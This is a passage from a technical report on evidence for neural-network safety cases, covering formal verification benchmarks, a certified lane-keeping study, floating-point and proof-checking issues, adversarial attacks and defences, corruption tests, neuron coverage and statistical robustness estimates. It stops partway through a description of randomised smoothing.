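Another rule failed on 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is slow and far away. Inspection showed that the rule was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which might have been to turn. A safety case that uses proofs needs someone who can judge whether the rules are right, both when a proof fails and when it succeeds, since a successful proof of a badly written rule would not have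 prompted an inspection.

In the 2026 competition, the ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 combinations of a rule and a network. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, finding that the rule holds in 139 and fails in 47. Other benchmarks use larger networks.

| Network | Parameters | Settled by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | disputed: 123 or 200 of 200 |
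| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Residual networks for 100 classes of photograph | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network for 200 classes of photograph | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs could be active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others, so a tiny input set in an enormous network can be easier to verify than a wide set in a small one. For example, some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change. The questions about residual networks, which are image classifiers with shortcuts between layers, exclude every image that basic bound propagation could prove robust, so those scores understate how often verifiers succeed.

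The traffic-sign result is the least encouraging for a safety case. The networks store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save power, and the best of them labels 96 percent of German signs correctly. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 questions, which covered nine images. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 36 questions, and the other nine remain open.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the network loses accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network labels 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct when every pixel can change by up to 2/255, or about 0.008. This certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on astuteness for those test photographs. For a network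 trained for changes of 8/255, the two figures are only 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even that radius, about 0.03, is half the one in the underwater study.

Robustness is even harder to prove for language. The competition's language benchmark uses two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one of which detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that takes this list as input. For large networks, certificates based on random noise are often more practical, but they hold only with high probability.

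### Proving that a car stays in its lane

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (*Testing Between the Test Cases*, 2026) tried to prove a property of a whole drive, not just of a single image. They trained four networks to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each network takes a front-camera image and outputs a steering angle, while a separate controller keeps the speed at 20 miles per hour. Two networks drive on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

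The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, which is small for this task. Ghalan and colleagues first trained a larger network on each road and then trained the small ones to imitate it. They made the small networks wider rather than deeper because extra layers with the same number of ReLUs loosened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7.

For the input set, they rendered the road twice from the same camera position $p$, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then declared every blend of the two images:

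$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{fog}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s = 0$ the image is clear, and at $s = 1$ the fog is at full strength. The verifier handles one unknown number per image instead of thousands of separate pixel values.

The condition on the output comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on either side when the car is centred. If the steering is off by a constant small angle $\Delta\delta$ for $T$ seconds, the car drifts sideways by

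$$y = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the distance between the axles. Ghalan and colleagues set $T$ to 1.85 seconds, their estimate of how long a steering error lasts before the car either recovers or leaves the lane. Setting $y$ to 0.668 metres gives a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees.

An error in one frame hardly moves the car, so the test compares this tolerance with the average steering error along the lap. An earlier version used the single worst frame and rejected networks that drove well. At each position, the verifier cuts the range of the disturbance's strength $s$ into 16 slices, bounds how far the disturbance can move the steering in each slice, and takes the largest bound. A network gets a certificate if the average error stays within the tolerance whatever the strength at each position. The calculation takes a few minutes, whereas trying every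 combination of ten strengths at the arterial lap's 133 positions would take $10^{133}$ drives.

Ghalan and colleagues then compared the certificates with laps driven in the simulator at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the certificate is trivial because there is no disturbance.

| Road | Trained in | Condition | Furthest from lane centre | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
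| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | yes |
| Highway | clear only | night | left the lane | no |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left the lane | no |
| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | yes |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | yes |
| Arterial | clear only | fog | left the lane | no |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left the lane | no |
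| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left the lane | no |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | no |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | yes |

On the highway, the certificates match the driving results in every case. The first row is the most impressive, because that network was trained without fog and the calculation correctly predicted that it would handle it.

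On the arterial road, the network trained in all four conditions drove cleanly in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it for either condition. No single strength of fog or darkness, applied to the whole road, pushes the network's average steering error past the tolerance. However, the declared set also allows the strength to vary from one position to the next, and the verifier's search found patterns of strengths that push the error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Because these patterns belong to the set, no sound verifier could have issued a certificate. The simulator applies the same fog everywhere, so no lap could have shown the problem.

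Whether the refusals are false alarms depends on the road the safety case covers. Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the most harmful pattern. An engineer who can justify a limit on how quickly fog changes could declare a smaller set of fog patterns and might get a certificate. The fog result was probably marginal anyway. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks in all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

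Surprisingly, the network trained only in clear conditions steered worse in partial-strength arterial fog than at full strength. Its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance at full strength, so a calculation for that strength alone would have passed it, but the error rose to 1.01 at strength 0.41. In low sun, the error was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at strength 0.60. A network can evidently handle the clear image and the full-strength image but steer badly on something in between, which is a good reason to verify the whole range.

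Ghalan and colleagues also use these intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane, but this explanation is less convincing. The car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance, and nobody has yet driven it at strength 0.41, so something else must have contributed. For example, once a car has drifted, its camera records the road from positions that the calculation did not include, and an average over the lap can hide a large error on one bend.

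The certificate also covers only the change in steering that the disturbance causes, not the error the network already makes in clear conditions. This is why low sun could be certified on the arterial road even though the car used almost all of the 0.67 metres available, while night was not certified even though the car stayed within 0.30 metres.

The study is also limited to simulated driving on two roads at one low speed. The constant of 1.85 seconds was chosen by looking at when cars began to leave the lane on the highway. The highway verdicts stay the same when the constant varies by a factor of 1.7, but a value of 1.83 would bring the 1.01 for fog back under the limit.

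The blends may also differ from real fog. Thin fog still hides the far end of the road while the near part becomes clear, but a half-strength blend with thick fog leaves the far end half visible. Ghalan and colleagues had first tried a physical model of fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. A safety case would therefore need a side-claim that the network responds to the blends as it would to real fog, supported by measurements from a real road.

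### Norm balls and physical hazards

The choice of blends was a response to a common objection to robustness proofs. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a norm ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could form. They conclude that a bound over such a ball provides no information about real disturbances.

This claim is slightly too strong, since a proof for the whole ball would also cover the night-time image. In practice, the proof fails because a ball large enough to contain that image also contains images that show a different object or nothing recognisable. The failure is uninformative, because the counterexample may be coloured static that the car will never encounter. Proofs do succeed for small balls, but these contain little more than the original image with slight noise added.

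The objection hardly applies when the inputs are physical quantities. Every point in an ACAS Xu input set consists of a distance, angles and two speeds, and an engineer can decide which combinations are possible. The same is true of a competition benchmark from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 of its questions, which include whether the estimate stays within a given range when up to 16 readings are off by as much as 40 percent.

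For images, the usual response is to describe the hazard with a few numbers and verify over those, as the steering study did. One competition benchmark puts a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce slanted versions of each digit. The verifier then proves a property of the two networks together, and six tools settled all 72 questions. The proof's relevance depends on how realistic the second network's images are. Another benchmark covers a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. This is a physical disturbance, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Engineers can therefore choose between small sets that are easy to prove and larger, more realistic ones that need extra side-claims. For a safety case, the larger sets are usually better, because road tests can check a side-claim about fog but can't make a proof about such tiny movements more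 relevant.

### The function in the proof and the program in the car

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the problem with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

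$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}$$

On the real numbers, SoftSign always increases with $x$. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its computed value falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at $x = 15.000003$. So even a correct proof that the real-valued function never decreases would not hold for the program.

Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order differs between chips and software libraries. According to *TAO* (2025), the order can even differ between two runs on the same system, and proofs that assume exact real-number arithmetic can certify networks that fail when a computer runs them.

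This matters more when the margin is small. In the two-input example, the margin is at least 0.15 and 32-bit rounding changes numbers of that size by about a ten-millionth, so no rounding error could flip the label. But errors build up in a deep network, and someone who understands the arithmetic could look for inputs where the margin is almost zero. The natural remedy is to require the margin to exceed the largest error that rounding could cause, rather than just zero. The competition tool PyRAT allows for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor, but the deployed program may round differently.

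A more thorough remedy is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 percent and an incorrect one for 3 percent, and left the rest unsettled. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, a safety case therefore has to rely on a proof about the real-valued function and a side-claim that the program computes nearly the same thing.

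The network that is verified can also differ from the one that runs before any arithmetic takes place. Developers typically train a network in one piece of software, export it to a common file format and give the file to a verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that each conversion may change the network slightly. It proposes defining the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and using that definition both to run the network and to check the verifier's results.

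### Checking the verifier's answer

The verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or an invalid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

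A false proof is worse than an invalid counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, because it could put an unsafe network into service and is much harder to notice. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so the organisers had no way to detect a false proof. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, which is a reason to doubt its results on the 77 properties that α,β-CROWN could not prove.

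*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier can address this worry by writing out a proof that a separate, much simpler program checks. The proof lists every split, so the checker can confirm that the cases cover every possibility. For each case, the proof also gives multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction.

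For example, a proof that the two-input network's margin is always positive can start by assuming that it is not. If $h_2$ is active, this assumption means $1.35 - 2x_2 \le 0$, and the input set requires $x_2 \le 0.6$. Multiplying the second constraint by 2 and adding it to the first gives $1.35 \le 1.2$, which is false. If $h_2$ is inactive, the assumption becomes $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.05$. Since $x_1$ is at least 0.9 and $x_2$ is at most 0.6, the left side is at least 0.3, which is a contradiction. The checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. It can do this with exact fractions, so rounding errors inside the verifier cannot make it accept an invalid proof either.

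Proofs for real networks can be enormous because they record many intermediate facts, most of which the proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues remove the unnecessary facts while the verifier is running. Their best method shrinks proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but it slows the verifier by 7 to 20 percent. The competition does not yet require checkable proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

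The need for proof checkers is likely to grow as AI writes more of the verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding tool write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026 without any penalties. An assessor is unlikely to be able to review such a program line by line, but would not need to if a proof checker verified its results.

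## Adversarial attacks and coverage tests

An adversarial attack searches a norm ball for an input the network gets wrong, whereas a verifier must prove that the ball contains none. Attacks work on networks far too large to verify, because they only need to run the network many times. Finding such an input refutes the claim that the network is robust in that ball, but a search can miss counterexamples, so a failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that the search was strong.

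### How the search works

An attack needs a number that rises as the network gets closer to a mistake. The usual choice is the loss $L(x, y)$ from training, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. For an image $c$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the attack tries to solve

$$\max_{x}\; L(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Nobody has a fast method that always finds this maximum, so attacks settle for taking small steps uphill. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

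1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would increase or decrease the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel now differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually between ten and several thousand times, and check whether the label has changed.

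In symbols, with $\mathrm{Proj}$ for the fourth step,

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The two-input network used to illustrate verification has a counterexample when the constant in its margin is 0.25. At the centre of the ball, (1.0, 0.5), the margin is 0.15 and the label is right. The gradient there shows that raising $x_2$ lowers the margin and that changing $x_1$ has no effect. An attack from the centre with steps of 0.04 raises $x_2$ to 0.54 and then to 0.58, where the margin is −0.01 and the label is wrong.

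Suppose a developer rounds each input to the nearest 0.05 before it reaches the network. A tiny change to the input then usually does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves from its starting point. It finds no error, although the point (1.0, 0.6) still has a margin of −0.05. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. This search again moves $x_2$ to 0.54 and then 0.58, which rounds to 0.6 and gives the wrong label.

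### Defences that hid the gradient

Several published defences worked much like the rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them, intentionally or not, made the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, while staying within the limits the designers had set for an attacker.

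One of these defences turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers wrote an attack specifically for it and reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every pixel could change by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradient with a smooth approximation, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over many random resizings reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

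Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient may be hidden:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack that cannot see inside the network does better than one that can.
- Random guessing finds counterexamples that PGD misses.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.

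These checks are easy to run and worth running, but passing them is only weak evidence that a defence does not hide gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test, even though some defences hide gradients without showing these signs.

A better test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences reported testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences. They sent their results to the designers, who agreed in all but one case that the attacks worked.

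In one of the thirteen defenses, each layer kept only its largest values and set the rest to zero. This made the output change so abruptly that the gradient at one point was almost useless for predicting the output at nearby points. The designers had reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step of their attack and reduced the accuracy to 0.16 percent.

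Another defence was a detector that rejected an image if the network's scores shifted too much when noise was added. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of adversarial examples. PGD had been easy to detect because it makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Once they also accounted for the noise, every image fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. This matters for safety cases because designers may rely on a monitor to catch the network's mistakes.

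These attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Adaptive attacks have also broken most of the published language model defences that researchers have tested with them.

### Reporting an attack in a safety case

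Withstanding PGD is therefore very weak evidence of a network's robustness. The safety case should include an attack designed for the system as it will run, with any filters, rounding or detectors around the network. The thirteen defences' designers had mostly tried adaptive attacks themselves and still missed the weaknesses, so an assessor has good reason to want a separate team to design and run the attack.

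The case should also state what the attacker is assumed to know. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing set of assumptions must at least allow the attacker to know the network's design and training method and to try inputs on it. For a car on public sale, it is safer to assume someone will also extract the weights. Even if nobody is likely to attack the system, as with the underwater vehicle, testers should use everything they know about the network, because a claim about every image in a ball includes the images that are hardest to find.

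Finally, the case should report the search budget, meaning the number of steps, starting points and images the testers used. The budget measures how hard they looked, and they cannot assume that an attacker will stay within it. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a network is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Testers should increase the budget until further searching finds no new counterexamples. The designers of the defence with the largest values had used only 20 to 40 steps and a single starting point, although Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated starts can often lower the measured accuracy by 10 percent or more.

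### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for each network takes a lot of expert time, and the results are hard to compare. Researchers therefore also use AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks with fixed settings, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth makes random changes to square patches of the image and needs no gradient, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

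The choice of attack makes a big difference to a network's measured accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained by one method classified 51.31 percent of images correctly under a 50-step PGD attack, but only 42.43 percent under AutoAttack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each image, because defences that break these rules often only make adversarial examples harder to find. The table shows some of its figures from spring 2026. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

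| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under best known attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | top of the ranking | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | trained to make proofs easier | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | top of the ranking | 78.62% | 59.68% |

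Each figure in the last column is an upper limit on the network's astuteness on the test images, because a better attack could still lower it. A proof gives a lower limit. For the network that was trained to make proofs easier, a verifier has proved 32.24 percent of the images robust, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. For the top network, there is only the upper limit from attacks. A developer may have to choose between a network that is probably much more robust and one whose robustness is much lower but known almost exactly.

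The second-placed CIFAR-10 network shows why a standard suite such as AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive attack. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the network that now ranks first. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, and it appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An adaptive attack that replaced the operation's gradient with an approximation reduced accuracy to 73.10 percent, slightly below the original network's.

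The other figures may also be too high. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, had a program choose a combination of attacks and tested it on 45 of the ranking's best defences. The combination found more counterexamples than any earlier evaluation for 29 of them.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The highly ranked networks owe their robustness mainly to adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the images that result. It was also the basis of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not hide their gradients. Formally, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

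$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and developers then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Training with a single attack step takes much less computation but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, two single-step methods for a radius of 12/255 produced networks with 80 and 62 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs, but zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks had learned to resist the weak attack used in training but nothing stronger, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not reveal this.

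Training with a stronger attack can also go on for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy on attacked test images rose sharply around epoch 100, when the size of the weight adjustments was first reduced, and then fell as training continued. A safety case should therefore use the results of attacks on the final weights as evidence, rather than the fact that developers used adversarial training.

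Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop in accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings. Compared with ordinary training of exactly the same network design, the average drop was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, at the radii in the table. It was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, but exact comparisons were available for only ten networks. The comparisons are also imperfect because the accuracies of the ordinarily trained networks come from various published sources with different training methods.

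More training data and larger networks seem to reduce the loss of accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network in the table, but it is much larger and its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel found is 99.5 percent accurate.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy depends on the hazard. Suppose it adds eight mistakes per hundred ordinary images, and nobody has a motive to attack the system. The extra mistakes then happen every day, while the counterexamples it removes might never occur. But if a network checks faces at a secure door, someone may try thousands of altered images, and removing counterexamples could easily matter more than avoiding the extra mistakes.

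### Fog, blur and sensor noise

For hazards such as rain, which are not optimized to cause errors, testers can apply realistic damage to the test images and measure accuracy again. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are standard collections of such images, with many kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity.

Robustness to adversarial attacks may not carry over to tests with other kinds of image changes, such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4 percent correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones labelled 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent correctly. A developer who used adversarial training to support a claim about a car's safety in fog could therefore make the car more dangerous in fog.

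Adversarial training helps on average across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but this average is a poor guide for a safety case because a gain on noise can hide a large loss on fog. If the fault tree includes an event such as "misses a pedestrian in fog", the evidence should be the miss rate in fog, weighted by how often the car will encounter each fog density. Testers should include the middle severities, since one of the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues tested steered worse in partial fog than in full fog.

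The simulated corruptions must also resemble real ones. ImageNet-C applies its corruptions to a flat image. The newer ImageNet-3DCC accounts for the scene's geometry, so its fog can hide distant objects more than near ones. It also includes low light, motion blur and video compression. The results still need the same kind of side-claim about real fog as the steering proofs.

A corruption test is better when the hazard is natural and the safety case needs a failure rate. A worst-case attack is better when a person may be trying to cause the failure, or when even one failure in the set is unacceptable. Testers can also combine the two by searching over physical quantities instead of pixels. For example, they might search for the fog density, sun angle and camera tilt that together produce the largest steering error. Each counterexample is a situation that engineers can understand and try to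 reproduce on a test track.

### Neuron coverage

None of these tests shows how much of the network's behaviour remains untested. Code coverage partly measures this for ordinary software, but is uninformative for a neural network. In their 2017 work on the testing tool DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's hidden units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. They reasoned that a unit no test has activated may hide a fault, like a line of code that no test has run.

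The analogy is weak because a fault in a network is rarely confined to one unit. The two-input network with the constant 0.25 has two hidden units, and a single test at the centre of the ball activates both. Neuron coverage is then 100 percent and the test passes, but the label is wrong at (1.0, 0.6), where the same two units are active. The error comes from the size of their values, which neuron coverage does not measure.

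Experiments on larger networks have also been discouraging. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that coverage-guided tools had found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial examples, and that coverage contributed little. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attacks to raise neuron coverage as well as cause mistakes. Tests with higher coverage revealed fewer faults, looked less natural and led the network to predict a narrower range of labels.

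Supporters of coverage have responded with finer measures. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed one based on the distribution of values across a whole layer, and found that it tracks the diversity of a test set and helps uncover more varied mistakes. This makes coverage more useful for choosing new tests, but it does not justify a pass mark, because diverse tests can still miss the inputs that matter. A low score is more informative than a high one. If images from the road activate a group of units that no test image activates, the test set probably lacks something the car will meet.

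## Statistical estimates of robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network's output stays correct when a disturbance comes at random from a distribution $p$. It distinguishes a network that mislabels one image in a billion within a norm ball from one that mislabels every third image, whereas a verifier returns the same result for both. Estimating this probability only requires running the network many times, so it is possible for networks far too large to verify.

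According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), the probability of an error under disturbances drawn from $p$ is more informative than a verifier's yes or no. It is zero if no disturbance that $p$ can produce causes an error, and otherwise it measures how often disturbances that cause errors will occur.

### The choice of distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends heavily on $p$. For example, the two-input network from the discussion of verification, with the constant 0.25 in its margin, gives the wrong label wherever $x_2$ is above 0.575 within the ball of radius 0.1 around (1.0, 0.5). If every point in the ball is equally likely, the network is wrong an eighth of the time and its probabilistic robustness is 0.875. If the disturbance to $x_2$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03, the network is wrong about 0.6 percent of the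 time. If a faulty sensor always adds 0.08 to $x_2$, the network is always wrong and its probabilistic robustness is 0.

Differences this large also occur in practice. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tests a network that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes and labels 90.68 percent of undisturbed images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03 percent for changes in colour saturation but only 40.20 percent for motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on undisturbed images but reached only 40.74 percent for motion blur. A hospital would need to know how often its equipment blurs images before it could use either motion-blur figure.

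The distribution should also reflect which disturbances persist. Sensor noise changes from one image to the next, but a scratch on a lens affects every image. If random scratches cause an error with probability 0.01, one car in a hundred may misread a particular sign every time it passes.

### How many tests a claim needs

The simplest way to estimate the probability is to draw disturbances at random, run the network on each and count the errors. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no errors. If the true error rate were $q$, the chance of this would be $(1-q)^n$. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below $q$, the tester needs enough tests to make that chance at most 5 percent:

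$$(1 - q)^n \le 0.05$$

For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives $n = 29{,}956$ tests. A rule of thumb is $3/q$, so supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million tests. If one error occurs, the 1 in 10,000 claim requires about 47,400 tests. The tester must fix the number of tests in advance, because anyone who starts again after each error will eventually get a run with no errors.

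If every test disturbs the same photograph, the result applies only to that photograph. The argument in the underwater study depends on a separate error rate for each of many small regions. Showing an error rate below one in a million for each of 10,000 photographs would take about 30 billion runs of the network.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting to estimate very small probabilities with fewer runs. The technique dates from 1951 and breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

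For example, suppose the constant in the two-input network is 0.2004. The label is then wrong only where $x_2$ is above 0.5998, which is one thousandth of the ball. Multilevel splitting could find this figure as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random points from the ball and sort them by margin. The lowest 100 have margins below about 0.04.
2. Make ten copies of each of those 100 points and move every copy by many small random steps. Cancel any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above 0.04. This gives 1,000 new points spread across the low-margin region.
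3. About 100 of the new points have margins below 0.0036. Copy and move these in the same way, with 0.0036 as the limit.
4. About 100 of the resulting points have negative margins, which means the network mislabels them.

The estimate is the product of the three shares:

$$\Pr(m < 0) = \underbrace{\Pr(m < 0.04)}_{0.1} \times \underbrace{\Pr(m < 0.0036 \mid m < 0.04)}_{0.1} \times \underbrace{\Pr(m < 0 \mid m < 0.0036)}_{0.1} = 0.001$$

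The small steps also require running the network, so the method saves no runs in an example this easy. But each round reaches an event ten times rarer than the last, so nine rounds can reach a probability of one in a billion. With Webb and colleagues' settings of 10,000 points and 1,000 steps per round, nine rounds take about 90 million runs. Plain random testing would need about 100 billion runs to find 100 errors.

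Webb and colleagues tried multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 328 of 500 properties of this network hold and that the other 172 have counterexamples. Multilevel splitting found a counterexample for all 172, usually in about three seconds. Plain testing with ten billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. Both methods estimated the probability of an error as zero for all 328 properties that hold. Multilevel splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

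An estimate of zero does not prove that the network has no errors. The method returns zero whenever its estimate falls below a chosen cutoff, because without a cutoff it would never stop when no errors exist. It can also miss a small pocket of errors surrounded by points with high margins, because the first round will probably discard everything near the pocket. The points in a round all descend from the same few survivors, so they are not independent, and the zero-failure calculation does not apply to them. A safety case could use splitting to search for rare errors, but should support its numerical claims with plain random tests wherever the required error rate is high enough to make this practical.

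### Randomised smoothing

Random noise can also support a claim about every disturbance in a ball, if the developer is willing to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any network $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. At an image $x$, $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give after Gaussian noise has changed every pixel:

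$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. Certifying an image takes four steps:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it gives that label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9 percent confidence.
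4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, convert it to a radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Here $\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $\underline{p}$ of the curve below it.

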